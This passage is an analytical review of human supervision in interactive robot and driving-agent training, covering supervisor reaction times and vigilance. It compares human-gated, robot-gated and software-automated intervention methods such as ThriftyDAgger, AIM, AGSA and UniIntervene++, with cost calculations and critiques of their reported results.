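Even an alert supervisor needs time to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, most of them in simulators. Drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to respond to an alert or a critical event, and averages in individual tests ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Holding a device such as a phone added about 1.3 seconds. When drivers were responsible for monitoring the road, the average was 2.14 seconds, or about 21 steps in MetaDrive. A supervisor whose thumbs are already on a gamepad may well be faster.

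If EIL used its 15-step window there, a 21-step delay would leave the first six steps of the mistake labeled "good enough". A longer window would not fully solve the problem. Response times varied more in situations where they were longer on average, so any fixed window would be too short for some takeovers and too long for others.

A missed takeover affects each method differently. HG-DAgger loses a correction but learns nothing false, because it ignores the agent's own steps. EIL labels the bad steps as acceptable, and RLIF gives them the same reward of 0 as good ones. In HIRL, if the person overlooks a catastrophe, the Blocker is trained on it as an example of a safe action. The labelling errors in *Road Runner* show that a few such mistakes can do a lot of damage, whatever their cause.

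PVP's limit on undesirable actions depends on κ, the probability per step that the agent makes a mistake and the supervisor misses it. If the agent makes a mistake on 10% of steps and the supervisor misses a tenth of them, κ is 1%. If the supervisor then detects 30% fewer mistakes, as in the driving experiment, they catch 63% instead of 90%, and κ rises to 3.7%. To keep training equally safe as the supervisor's attention declines, the agent would have to reduce its mistakes from 10% of steps to 2.7% over the same period.

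Constant watching may also make corrections worse. Operators who have watched passively for a long time can find it hard to work out what has gone wrong and choose the right response, according to *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a similar problem among programmers who review code written by AI agents and struggle to find and fix even simple faults.

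In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after driving itself for 19 minutes, on its second lap of a set route. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The system relied on its operator to brake in an emergency, but the operator was looking down toward a phone and looked up only about one second before the impact. The operator had spent 34% of the time glancing at the phone, according to SiliconANGLE (2019). US accident investigators concluded in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They described the long distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency" and criticised Uber for not guarding against it.

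Short sessions therefore also limit the decline in the supervisor's attention, a benefit the labour formula doesn't include. PVP4Real's seven minutes of supervision end before attention usually declines much, while HIL-SERL's training took between one and six hours per task. Breaks can at least partly restore vigilance, so dividing a long session into shorter ones may help.

Some tasks may not need constant attention. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), people supervised simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours, about as long as the *Pong* session. The vehicles needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and participants were distracted almost half the time. Yet four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the session, and the second-best did well by switching attention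 back to the task periodically. Periodic checks can work if a late response only delays the task, but not if the car will leave the road within two seconds.

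## Can the agent decide when to call the supervisor?

In robot-gated methods, the agent decides when to call the supervisor, who no longer has to watch constantly. Fewer calls save more of the supervisor's time, but the method is less safe if the agent can't tell when it needs help.

### What a call costs

A supervisor who watches a training run of 40,000 steps at ten steps per second spends 4,000 seconds on it. Suppose instead that the supervisor comes only when called, is in control for 1,200 seconds in total, and needs 5 seconds at the start of each call to take in the scene. With n calls, the run takes up

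1,200 + 5n seconds

of the supervisor's time. Forty calls come to 1,400 seconds, about a third of the time for constant watching. At 560 calls the total is 4,000 seconds and the saving has vanished. By then the agent calls once for every seven seconds of driving, and the supervisor steers for about two seconds each time.

A fixed budget of help limits the number of calls in advance. Between calls, the supervisor can also look after other agents.

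| Schedule | Supervisor's time | Who has to notice a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Constant watching | 4,000 s | The supervisor |
| On request, 40 calls | 1,400 s | The agent |
| On request, 560 calls | 4,000 s | The agent |
| Budget of 100 calls | up to 1,700 s | The agent |
| Shared by two agents, 40 calls each | 2,800 s for both | Each agent, which may then have to wait |

A third agent would bring the last row to 4,200 seconds, longer than the run, so calls would pile up. The budget row assumes that limiting calls doesn't make each one longer.

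The calculation also assumes that the agent can wait for the supervisor. A simulator can pause and a robot arm can usually stop where it is, but a car moving at 36 km/h travels 50 metres during a five-second wait.

### EnsembleDAgger: disagreement as a warning

An agent can look for states where it may need help by comparing the outputs of several policies. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) trains an ensemble of neural networks on data from the same supervisor. Training pushes the networks toward similar actions in familiar states, but their outputs may differ in unfamiliar ones.

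Suppose that five networks propose steering values of 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12. The average is 0.10 and the variance is 0.0002. In an unfamiliar state, they propose −0.4, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The average is still 0.10, but the variance is 0.092, 460 times as large.

The agent may execute its average action ā_n only if it passes two tests:

- *Doubt rule*: the variance is at most χ.
- *Discrepancy rule*: ‖ā_n − a_h‖² is at most τ.

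The second test needs the supervisor's action a_h at every step, so the original method saves no human effort. Menda and colleagues wanted to make training safer, and their supervisors were programs. *CubeDAgger* (2025) notes that this arrangement avoids the delay of a human decision when control changes hands. Later researchers used the doubt rule alone as a robot gate that calls the supervisor when the variance exceeds a threshold.

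On a simulated pendulum, the doubt rule let the agent act only near states it had data for. The discrepancy rule also let it act in scattered and often dangerous states where its action happened to match the supervisor's. In a simulated running task, the doubt rule produced better agents with the same loss of performance during training.

### Where uncertainty and the need for help differ

The doubt rule relies on the supervisor staying well away from danger, which makes unfamiliar states more likely to be dangerous. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that this conflates safety with familiarity. In some tasks the supervisor must regularly pass close to danger. For example, every demonstration of threading a ring over a peg includes the point where the ring has little clearance, so the robot's networks may agree on an action there even if it is a few millimetres off and makes the robot fail.

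The networks can also disagree when no help is needed. If a supervisor sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, the networks may disagree about which side to choose, although either would work. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) suggests this as a reason why uncertainty was less useful with human supervisors than with programs that always choose the same action in the same situation.

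Cai and colleagues illustrate both kinds of error with two drives in MetaDrive. When a car ahead suddenly turned right, the supervisor wanted to step in, but the variance did not trigger a call. The variance did trigger a call on a curve that a more experienced agent could already handle.

### ThriftyDAgger: novelty, risk and a budget

ThriftyDAgger adds a second reason to call. It measures *novelty* by the variance of an ensemble of five policies, and *risk* by how unlikely the robot is to finish the task. A value function Q_G estimates the discounted probability of reaching the goal. Its TD target is 1 when the robot has reached the goal, and otherwise

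γ · Q_G(s′, π(s′))

Risk is then 1 − Q_G(s,a). The robot doesn't use Q_G to choose actions, so the estimate only has to separate risky states from the rest. But the method needs a signal that the task has succeeded, and HG-DAgger and PVP don't need one.

The robot calls the supervisor if either novelty or risk is above its threshold. It takes back control only when its proposed action is close to the supervisor's and the risk is below a second, lower threshold. The gap between the two risk thresholds prevents control from switching back and forth between them.

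A person sets a target rate for calls, such as 1% of steps, instead of choosing the calling thresholds by hand. If the robot has visited 5,000 states, the novelty threshold is the value that only 50 of them exceed, and the risk threshold is set the same way. Because each trigger has its own 1%, the total can approach 2%. In one experiment, 1.15% of steps triggered a call for novelty and 0.79% for risk. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that such triggers are only as good as their estimates of novelty and risk.

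Hoque and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm that had to place a ring over a cylinder. A person controlled the arm through a keyboard. Each interactive method started with 30 demonstrations and then ran for 10,000 steps. SafeDAgger calls when a classifier predicts that the robot's action would differ too much from the supervisor's, and LazyDAgger adds a stricter rule for handing back control. The human steps below exclude the demonstrations:

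| Method | Interventions | Human steps | Success alone | Success with a supervisor on hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 57% | 20 of 20 |
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 24% | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 48% | 11 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 73% | 20 of 20 |

With a budget of 1%, ThriftyDAgger's supervisor was in control for 42% of the run. The budget limits only how often calls begin, and the strict rule for handing back control makes them long.

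ThriftyDAgger collected 2.4 times as many corrections as HG-DAgger, which may explain its higher success rate better than the timing of its calls to the supervisor does. In a block-stacking task, it again used more human steps than HG-DAgger (4,196 compared with 2,858) but succeeded less often (52% compared with 56%). When a surgical robot learned to route a cable, the two methods used similar amounts of human control. ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10, which is too small a difference to rank them.

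On the ring task, letting the agent decide when to call still saves watching time, because HG-DAgger's supervisor had to watch all 10,000 steps. ThriftyDAgger would lose that saving only if its supervisor needed about 70 steps to take in the scene at each of the 84 calls.

Ten people then supervised three simulated robots at once while playing a card-matching game between calls. With ThriftyDAgger they found 33 pairs on average and the robots completed 9.2 tasks, versus 20.9 pairs and 5.1 tasks with LazyDAgger. With HG-DAgger the robots also completed 5.1 tasks, but participants had no time for the game. Even with ThriftyDAgger, participants controlled a robot for about half of the session, so one person could not have supervised many more robots.

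### AIM: learning where a person would step in

AIM (Adaptive Intervention Mechanism) replaces the ensemble with a proxy value Q_I(s,a) that is high where a person would intervene. It reverses the signs of PVP's labels, so +1 now marks the agent's deviation and −1 the supervisor's action:

J_AIM = E[(Q_I(s,a_h) + 1)²] + E[f · (Q_I(s,a_n) − 1)²]

Both terms use states from the human buffer. The factor f is 1 if ‖a_n − a_h‖² exceeds a threshold ε, and 0 otherwise. In PVP, a_n is the action the agent proposed at the time. In AIM, it comes from the current policy, so the labels change as the agent learns.

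Suppose the supervisor steered 0.4 in some state, the agent would steer 0 there, and ε is 0.05. The squared difference is 0.16, which is above ε, so training pushes the value of the agent's action toward +1. If the agent would later steer 0.3 in that state, the squared difference is 0.01, which is below ε, and the +1 label disappears. The value of steering 0.3 then probably falls toward −1, because the network still learns −1 for the nearby action 0.4.

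As in PVP, a TD loss without a reward spreads these values to states where nobody intervened:

J_TD = E[(Q_I(s,a) − γ · max Q̂_I(s′,a′))²]

With γ = 0.99, a value of +1 at a mistake becomes 0.90 ten steps earlier, so the agent can call before it makes the mistake. But reversing the signs makes the max select the next action that the supervisor would object to most, even if the agent would never choose it, whereas in PVP the max selects the best next action. Using the policy's own next action instead of the max, as TD3 does, would avoid this.

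Q_I only decides when to call the supervisor. The policy learns by cloning the corrections, as in HG-DAgger. Cai and colleagues trained the other interactive imitation methods' policies the same way so that they could compare the gates.

Training proceeds as follows:

1. The supervisor watches the first two drives and takes over when necessary. These drives provide the data for a first version of Q_I.
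2. The program sets ε to the average squared difference between the agent's actions and the supervisor's in the human buffer.
3. It sets the calling threshold β so that 5% of the states in the agent's own buffer have a higher Q_I under the current policy.
4. The agent drives alone and calls when Q_I(s,a_n) exceeds β.
5. The supervisor stays in control until the squared difference between the two actions is at most ε.
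6. The program keeps updating the policy, Q_I and β.

Cai and colleagues say that calls become rarer because the agent's actions increasingly match the corrections, which lowers Q_I. But β is a percentile of those same values, so if they all fell by the same amount, β would fall with them and 5% of the states would still exceed it. Calls can become rarer if the agent now visits easier states than those in its buffer. They can also become shorter, because ε stays fixed while the agent's actions get closer to the supervisor's.

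On a toy road with no other traffic, the agent gradually stopped calling the supervisor. After 2,000 steps, it called only near the traffic cones and a roadblock. After 3,000 steps, it no longer called at the roadblock, and after 4,000 it did not call at all. ThriftyDAgger was still calling near both obstacles after 4,000 steps.

### What lies behind AIM's 40% gain

In the main comparison, Cai and colleagues gave each method up to 2,000 steps of the supervisor's attention. Every step counted toward this limit for the human-gated methods, but only steps under the supervisor's control counted for the robot-gated ones. The supervisor in MetaDrive was a trained network that completed 84% of its own test drives.

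| Method | MetaDrive: supervisor steps | MetaDrive: total steps | MetaDrive: success | MiniGrid: supervisor steps | MiniGrid: total steps | MiniGrid: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 900 | 2,000 | 0.61 | 200 | 2,000 | 0.20 |
| PVP | 400 | 2,000 | 0.62 | 200 | 2,000 | 0.34 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 2,000 | 3,600 | 0.60 | 2,000 | 5,600 | 0.38 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 2,000 | 9,500 | 0.58 | 2,000 | 7,400 | 0.42 |
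| AIM | 1,900 | 7,700 | 0.82 | 400 | 4,400 | 0.63 |

Cai and colleagues report that AIM improves on ThriftyDAgger by 40% in takeover cost and learning efficiency, but they don't explain how they calculated the figure. It is close to the difference in MetaDrive success rates, where AIM's 0.82 is 41% higher than ThriftyDAgger's 0.58. In MetaDrive, the supervisor was in control for only 5% fewer steps with AIM, and AIM's intervention rate was slightly higher (24% compared with 21%). But in MiniGrid, AIM used 80% fewer supervisor steps and still had the higher success rate.

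The comparison between AIM and PVP depends on what counts as effort. AIM did better for the same amount of attention, but in MetaDrive its supervisor was in control for almost five times as many steps, and its agent had almost four times as much driving to learn from.

The published results also omit the number of calls, which determines whether a person would save time. At ten steps per second, AIM's MetaDrive run lasts 770 seconds, with the supervisor in control for 190 of them. If a person needed 5 seconds to take in the scene at each call, they would save no time over constant watching once there were 116 calls, or one for every 16 steps under the supervisor's control. The experiments don't include this delay because their supervisor was a network, which needs no time to take in the scene. Cai and colleagues list as a limitation that they didn't test the method with people.

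There is good evidence that the TD loss matters. AIM's success rate in MetaDrive fell to 0.57 without it, about the same as ThriftyDAgger's. AIM's rate was 0.61 when Cai and colleagues used the labels as rewards instead of values.

The corrections that AIM's agent requested were also useful training data. A new policy cloned only from them did about as well as one cloned from corrections in PVP, where the human decides when to intervene.

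### AGSA: training the gate from human judgements

AIM assumes that the supervisor acts correctly. Xue, An and Yan, in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, assume only that people can judge whether a call was useful and which of two attempts went better. Their method, AGSA, trains a separate *gating agent* to decide when to call:

1. The gating agent estimates the long-run value of calling and of not calling, and calls if calling is worth more.
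2. The supervisor indicates whether the call was justified.
3. The supervisor takes control for a fixed number of steps, four in the experiments.
4. The supervisor indicates whether this stretch went better than their previous one.

The comparisons train a reward model. If it gives two stretches total scores of R₁ and R₂, it predicts that the supervisor will prefer the first with probability

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

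Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73%. The gating agent's reward combines the judgement from step 2 with the model's scores, multiplied by 0.03.

The driving agent receives a reward of −1 for the step before each call and 0 otherwise, as in RLIF, but it doesn't train on the supervisor's steps. It therefore can't pick up bad habits from clumsy steering or learn anything directly from good steering.

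Xue and colleagues also prove that, during training, the agent and supervisor together perform at most 2ε_r/(1 − γ)² worse than the better of the two, where ε_r is the reward model's largest error. With γ = 0.99, this bound is 20,000 times the error. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, total returns can't exceed 100, so the guarantee rules out nothing once the error reaches 0.005.

The practical results are more informative because they involved real people, students who could use a keyboard but had little or no experience with MetaDrive. Xue and colleagues added random control delays and speed changes to imitate remote operation. Each run lasted 20,000 steps. The safety cost counted collisions and departures from the road.

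| Method | Steps that needed the supervisor | Safety cost in training | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 20,000 | 64 | 0.17 |
| RLIF | 20,000 | 63 | 0.19 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 17,300 | 55 | 0.00 |
| Gate that imitates human decisions | 9,400 | 66 | 0.00 |
| AGSA | 7,900 | 51 | 0.40 |

AGSA needed the supervisor for 60% fewer steps than the human-gated methods and had twice their success rate. But PVP had reached a success rate of 0.46 with human supervisors in the same simulator after 10,000 steps, without the added delays. The trial is therefore better evidence that AGSA copes with poor supervision than that it would beat PVP with a skilled supervisor.

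EnsembleDAgger's settings may also have hurt its performance. Xue and colleagues set its variance threshold in MetaDrive to 0.01, ten times the value Cai and colleagues used.

Participants rated the concentration they needed at 1.6 out of 5 with AGSA, 4.5 with PVP and 4.7 with RLIF. AGSA's low rating is surprising if the calls lasted only four steps, since 7,900 steps would then amount to almost 2,000 calls. At ten steps per second, AGSA would save no time over constant watching if the supervisor needed just 0.6 seconds to get oriented at each call. The burden would be lower if many calls came in quick succession, because the supervisor would already know the scene.

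Tests with simulated supervisors isolate the effect of the gate. When Xue and colleagues kept AGSA's training for the driving agent but replaced the gate with an ensemble, the average score fell from 118 to 18 on a two-legged walking task, but only from 94 to 81 on a simpler hopping task. The simulated feedback came from the true task reward, so it was more reliable than a person's would be.

### One supervisor for many robots

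If several robots call at once, somebody has to decide which one gets help first. In the *Fleet-DAgger* study, each robot receives a priority score, and a free supervisor goes to the robot with the highest one. Hoque and colleagues judge these rules by the *return on human effort*:

(M/N) · total reward / (1 + human time)

M is the number of supervisors, N is the number of robots, and human time is measured in hundreds of steps. If 100 robots with 10 supervisors complete 1,000 tasks and use 9,900 steps of human time, the return is (10/100) × 1,000/(1 + 99) = 1. If they completed the same tasks with about half the human time, the return would be 2.

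The C.U.R. rule sends supervisors first to robots that have failed and need a reset, then to uncertain robots, and then to robots at risk of failing. At the start of training, it leaves failed robots idle so that the supervisors can spend their time teaching. In its creators' simulations with 100 robots and 10 programs acting as supervisors, C.U.R. achieved up to 8.8 times the return of other rules.

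The trained policies, however, differed less than the returns. Hoque and colleagues ran each one for another 10,000 steps with no further teaching and counted the successes:

| Rule used in training | Two-legged walking | Four-legged walking | Turning a cube in a robotic hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 746 | 207 | 7,360 |
| Uncertainty first | 618 | 257 | 3,032 |
| Uncertainty and chance of failure first | – | – | 4,296 |
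| C.U.R. | 771 | 257 | 6,033 |

Random assignment produced the best policy for the cube task and beat the uncertainty rule in two of the three tasks. It used the same total human time as C.U.R., but the uncertainty rules may have used a different amount. Still, the result gives little reason to trust uncertainty as a guide to where teaching is most useful.

Adding supervisors helped only up to a point. In the walking tasks, a single supervisor for 100 robots spent all their time on resets and couldn't keep up. Ten supervisors gave the highest return on effort, and the robots had hardly more successes with 50 supervisors than with 25.

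The simulations also assumed that supervisors could switch between robots and understand each situation instantly. When two people then supervised four physical arms that pushed blocks, C.U.R. beat the other rules by only a small margin.

### Calling only when stuck

An agent can call the supervisor much less often if it needs help only when it can't recover by itself, such as after knocking an object off the table. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) train a classifier to recognise these irreversible states. The agent calls when it estimates a probability below 0.5 that its state is reversible. The supervisor then resets the scene and labels which states since the last reset were reversible. The agent learns the task itself from a reward.

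Labelling takes little time because every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so the supervisor only has to find where the recording changes from reversible to irreversible. The supervisor checks the middle of the recording, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. A recording of 25,000 states takes about 15 labels.

In two simulated manipulation tasks, the agents needed 80 and 124 resets, or about one every 25,000 steps. At ten steps per second, that would be one call to the supervisor every 42 minutes. But the agents also needed 1,021 labels in the first task and 2,083 in the second.

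The method saves time by letting the agent fail and then call the supervisor, so it suits failures like a dropped peg but not a collision. If the classifier mistakes an irreversible state for a reversible one, the agent can practise uselessly for a long time. In these two tasks, scheduled resets every 200,000 or 100,000 steps limited this useless practice, but at ten steps per second the longer interval would still last more than five and a half hours.

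*Reward-DAgger* (2026) uses estimates of task progress to decide when to call for help. Human supervisors also seem to respond to task progress. The estimates come from a general-purpose reward model, so they avoid the retraining or recalibration that gates based on the current policy need as the policy changes.

### What happens when the agent fails to call

A human-gated supervisor can miss a mistake while watching, but if a robot-gated agent fails to call, nobody is watching at all. In the ring task, LazyDAgger's trained robot failed in 9 of 20 attempts although a supervisor was available throughout. It either didn't call when it needed help or called and didn't get enough. ThriftyDAgger had no failures, but 20 attempts are too few to rule out a failure rate of more than one in ten.

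Missed calls are also hard to learn from because they produce no correction, whereas a supervisor who answers an unnecessary call can show that nothing was wrong. In AGSA, people judge only the calls that the gating agent makes, so it gets no direct feedback on the calls it misses. The gate and the policy also learn from much the same data, so both can be wrong about the same situation.

Constant watching is not always safer. AGSA's safety cost in training was 51, compared with 64 for PVP and 63 for RLIF, which both had supervisors watching every step. Those supervisors were inexperienced and their controls were delayed, so PVP and RLIF might be safer than AGSA with an alert and practised supervisor.

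A lower threshold reduces missed calls but causes more false alarms. In the 4,000-second example, 100 unnecessary calls would add 500 seconds to the 1,400 for the 40 useful ones. The supervisor would still save more than half the time needed to watch the whole run, so an agent can call more readily when each call takes little time. But a lower threshold doesn't help when the gate is confident but wrong, as when the car ahead suddenly turned and the networks' outputs gave no warning.

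## Can software take over the supervisor's work?

With a robot gate such as AIM, by Cai and colleagues, the agent decides when to ask for help, but a person still has to make the correction. In 2026, several teams automated the correction as well. The Blocker for Atari games had already done this in a simple way, by replacing a forbidden action with a safe one. A robot arm that has jammed a plug against the edge of a socket needs more help, because freeing the plug can take many well-chosen movements.

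### AutoSERL: recovery from one demonstration

*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, the AutoSERL paper, first describes why operators take over when they train a robot with HIL-SERL, which combines human corrections with a reward for success. They take over when the arm hovers around one spot, keeps moving away from the target, is about to hit an obstacle, or gets stuck against the object.

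To automate these takeovers, a person records one demonstration and marks two points on its path, a safe one to retreat to and one where the robot is in firm contact with the object. The software then applies three rules:

- *Return to the path.* A window slides forward along the demonstrated path. If the gripper is more than 2 cm from the nearest point in the window, the software steers it to within 0.5 cm of that point, unless this would pull it backward.
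- *Replay.* If the gripper advances less than 0.5 cm in 20 steps between the two marked points, the software moves it to the safe point and replays the demonstration from there to the point of contact.
- *Stop helping.* Once the robot succeeds in an attempt with fewer than ten interventions, the software never intervenes again.

On six tasks, such as inserting a plug and hanging up a spoon, the trained robots succeeded in all 50 test attempts. AutoSERL reached this level sooner than HIL-SERL on three tasks, at the same time on two and later on one, although HIL-SERL started with 20 demonstrations. In this comparison, objects always started in the same place. The robot learned to insert the plug in 54 steps from a demonstration that took 99, so it did more than copy the path.

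The rules depend on each other. Without the replay rule, the robot did worse than with no help at all, because the return rule could steer it into places where it got stuck. When the help never stopped, performance on the drawer-opening task peaked and then declined.

A single path also contains little information about unusual failures. In a later test, the gripper closed without catching the ring it was supposed to move. AutoSERL returned the arm to the path, and the robot continued with an empty gripper.

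### UniIntervene: stepping in when progress stalls

*UniIntervene* replaces the distance from a path with an estimate of progress. Before training, its developers fit a value function V to recorded successes and failures. In a successful recording, V should rise evenly from 0 to 1. During training, a network estimates the recent shortfall in progress:

R = (1 − V_t) · Σ 0.9^i · (0.005 − ΔV_{t−i}), for i = 0 to 7

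Here ΔV is the change in value over one step, and the factor 0.9^i gives recent steps more weight. The software takes over when σ(R) is at least 0.5, or equivalently when R is at least 0. This happens when the value has risen by an average of no more than 0.005 per step over the last eight steps. In a successful attempt of 42 steps, the value should rise by about 0.024 per step, so the robot has to slow to about a fifth of that pace before the software takes over. The factor 1 − V_t is meant to lower the risk score near the end of the task, but it can't change the decision at this threshold because it affects only the size of R, not its sign.

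The rule resembles how people behaved in the *Q-OIL* data, where they took over after progress stalled. To make the correction, the software searches a memory of 120 or 240 recorded situations for the closest match to the current one. Each recorded situation is paired with a better state that the robot reached later in the same attempt. A recovery policy, trained to imitate such recordings, then steers the robot toward the state paired with the match.

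Over five tasks, the robots succeeded in 88% of test attempts, compared with 81% for HIL-SERL. People were in control for 14.6% of the training steps, compared with 34.3% for HIL-SERL. With 100 test attempts per method, the difference in success could be due to chance, but the reduction in human control was large on every task.

The value function and the recovery policy stay fixed while the agent improves, so help that suits the agent early in training can later take away practice it needs.

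### UniIntervene++: learning who should be in control

In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues from the same laboratory train a *scheduler* alongside the agent. It chooses who controls the robot next:

- the agent's current policy, for a limited number of steps
- a return to a demonstrated path
- a scripted routine, called CodePolicy, that combines preset arm and gripper movements with estimates of where the objects are

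The return is available only if the robot can reach a suitable point on the path, and the routine only if it can find a workable plan. When the chosen controller finishes after k steps, the scheduler receives the reward

R = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(k−1) · r_(k−1) − c_help − c_dur · min(k/K, 1)

The first terms are the task reward earned along the way. The penalty c_help is zero for the agent's own policy and a fixed amount for each of the two kinds of help. The last term penalizes all three controllers for the time they take, up to a maximum reached after K steps.

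Suppose that c_help is 0.1, c_dur is 0.05, K is 50 and γ is 0.99. A routine that completes the task on its 50th step earns a discounted reward of 0.61, or 0.46 after 0.15 in charges. The agent's policy would earn 0.56 for the same result, but would average only 0.26 if it succeeded half the time and earned nothing otherwise. With these invented charges, the scheduler should choose the agent over a routine that always succeeds once the agent succeeds in about 84% of attempts.

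The scheduler learns the value of each choice with a variant of DQN. It discounts the value of the next decision by γ^k to compare long and short choices. A person, not the scheduler, decides when to override the robot. The reward doesn't penalize these takeovers, so the scheduler isn't directly rewarded for reducing that person's work.

The agent itself learns as in HIL-SERL. Steps under the control of the software go into the same demonstration buffer as human corrections.

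### Testing the agent without help

If the routine works from the start and the agent doesn't, the scheduler may keep choosing the routine. The agent then gets little practice, and the scheduler's estimate of its ability goes out of date. To prevent this, the program periodically gives the agent control for a stretch of B steps. The agent passes the test if

progress along the path ≥ η · the demonstration's progress over B steps

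and it never strays more than a set distance from the path. If the demonstration covers 10 cm in that stretch and η is 0.6, the agent must advance at least 6 cm along the path. Moving 10 cm sideways would not count, but completing the task is always a pass. After several passes in a row, the stretches get longer. They get shorter if the agent strays too far or somebody has to stop it for safety.

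The test result only sets the length of later stretches. The scheduler learns from the ordinary reward the agent earns during them. Because the test compares the agent with a demonstration, an agent that has found a better route could fail it unless the agent finishes the task in time.

On the ring task, the agent's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training, and its success rate without help rose from 0% to 88%.

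### Results on five tasks

Lin and colleagues compared four methods on one robot arm, with 60 test attempts per task. Each cell shows the success rate and then the human intervention rate, both in per cent.

| Task | HIL-SERL | AutoSERL | UniIntervene | UniIntervene++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a ring | 83.33 / 39.15 | 53.33 / 17.07 | 85.00 / 25.32 | 88.33 / 0.30 |
| Inserting a tube | 85.00 / 39.65 | 80.00 / 0.10 | 73.33 / 15.80 | 91.67 / 2.58 |
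| Inserting a USB plug | 90.00 / 51.68 | 88.33 / 3.91 | 90.00 / 9.90 | 96.67 / 0.96 |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 85.00 / 63.11 | 80.00 / 16.80 | 90.00 / 10.90 | 86.67 / 0.01 |
| Folding a towel | 75.00 / 76.57 | 66.67 / 33.55 | 80.00 / 32.30 | 85.00 / 0.00 |
| **Average** | **83.67 / 54.03** | **73.67 / 14.29** | **83.67 / 18.84** | **89.67 / 0.77** |

UniIntervene++ succeeded in 269 of 300 test attempts and HIL-SERL in 251. Luck in the tests alone would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time, but another training run could also change the scores.

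The drop in human control is much larger, though the robot did not need less help overall. People controlled 54.03% of the steps with HIL-SERL. With UniIntervene++, software or a person controlled slightly more, 56.04%, but almost all of that help came from software.

HIL-SERL's rate also depends on more than the algorithm. On the whiteboard task, it was 30.5% in the laboratory's earlier paper and 63.1% in this one, although the success rate was 85% in both. UniIntervene's rate was 10.9% in both papers. Differences between operators or set-ups may therefore explain part of the gap between the two methods.

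The team then changed parts of the system on two tasks:

| Version | Moving a ring | Folding a towel |
|---|---|---|
| No help from software or people | 0% | 0% |
| No scripted routine | 0% | 0% |
| No return to the path | 50% | 47% |
| Random choice of controller | 75% | 80% |
| Full method | 88.33% | 85% |

On both tasks, the robot hardly ever succeeded without the scripted routine or a person's help, so it had almost no rewards to learn from. The learned scheduler made less difference. On the towel task, choosing controllers at random with fixed probabilities came within five percentage points of the full method. Every version with a scheduler kept the unassisted stretches, so the experiment doesn't show how much they contribute.

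The results also don't include the scripted routine's success rate on its own, so they don't show how much the agent improved on it. *Accelerating Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Agent Guidance* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2026) does report such a baseline for its system, in which a general-purpose model that interprets images proposes the corrections. The model alone never inserted a USB plug, because it couldn't locate the port precisely enough. But it could mark out a small region around the port, and a robot that explored only there learned the task in eight minutes.

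### The effort that the rate leaves out

Training UniIntervene++ took from 29 minutes for the USB plug to 131 minutes for the ring. At a human intervention rate of 0.30%, a person controlled the robot for about 24 seconds of the ring run. But people had to be ready to override it, mostly early in training, when the agent could get into unsafe states. The system doesn't alert them, so they have to notice the danger themselves. The team did not report how long people watched. If one person watched the whole ring run, that person watched for 131 minutes, as they would have with HIL-SERL.

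The rate also leaves out work before and between attempts. Someone has to record the demonstrations, provide a scripted routine for each task and set up software that estimates object positions. On the USB task, HIL-SERL's rate corresponds to 15 minutes of human control in a run of the same length, so UniIntervene++ saves a little under 15 minutes. If the routine and position estimates took two hours to prepare, UniIntervene++ would need nine such runs to make up that time. It would do so sooner if other tasks could use the same components.

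*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) also moved human work to before training. It trained a recovery policy on demonstrations of escaping from trouble, and a failure predictor on recordings that included failures. Failures that required a person fell by 73.1% during training on real robots, but someone first had to collect and select the recordings.

Training also requires a way to detect when the robot has succeeded. In AutoSERL, the developers labelled successes by hand, so the "fully automated" interventions did not remove people from training. Chen and colleagues report "zero human intervention", but they trained a classifier on 1,200 labelled examples for each task, recorded demonstrations and reset the scene by hand.

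Resets can take time even when the robot needs no corrections. For HIL-SERL, Luo and colleagues either scripted the resets or had the operator do them. In *ENPIRE* (2026), AI agents that write and run code reset the scene, sometimes to the hardest part of the task so that the robot practises it more. The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) notes that a model that plans each reset as it goes can respond to unexpected scenes, while reset code written in advance takes less compute to run. Some systems skip the reset and choose a next task that can start from the current scene.

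A supervisor can spend less time watching if software also detects when its own help has failed. *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that monitors the robot, starts a recovery and checks whether the scene is ready for another attempt. The model calls a person if the recovery fails or the robot has not learned a suitable one, and the person's demonstration then becomes training data. One operator can therefore look after several robots. On one task, human intervention fell from 87.5% in the first round of training to zero in the fourth. As with other robot-gated methods, the operator may never learn about a problem that the monitor misses.

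### Whose judgement does the agent learn from?

A human takeover can show what a person objected to and what they preferred instead. A takeover by AutoSERL shows only that the robot moved too far from a demonstrated path or stopped advancing along it. UniIntervene's takeovers reflect its estimate of progress toward success. A person might want the robot to handle a towel gently or keep clear of a nearby cup, but neither method would respond to rough handling that left the robot on course.

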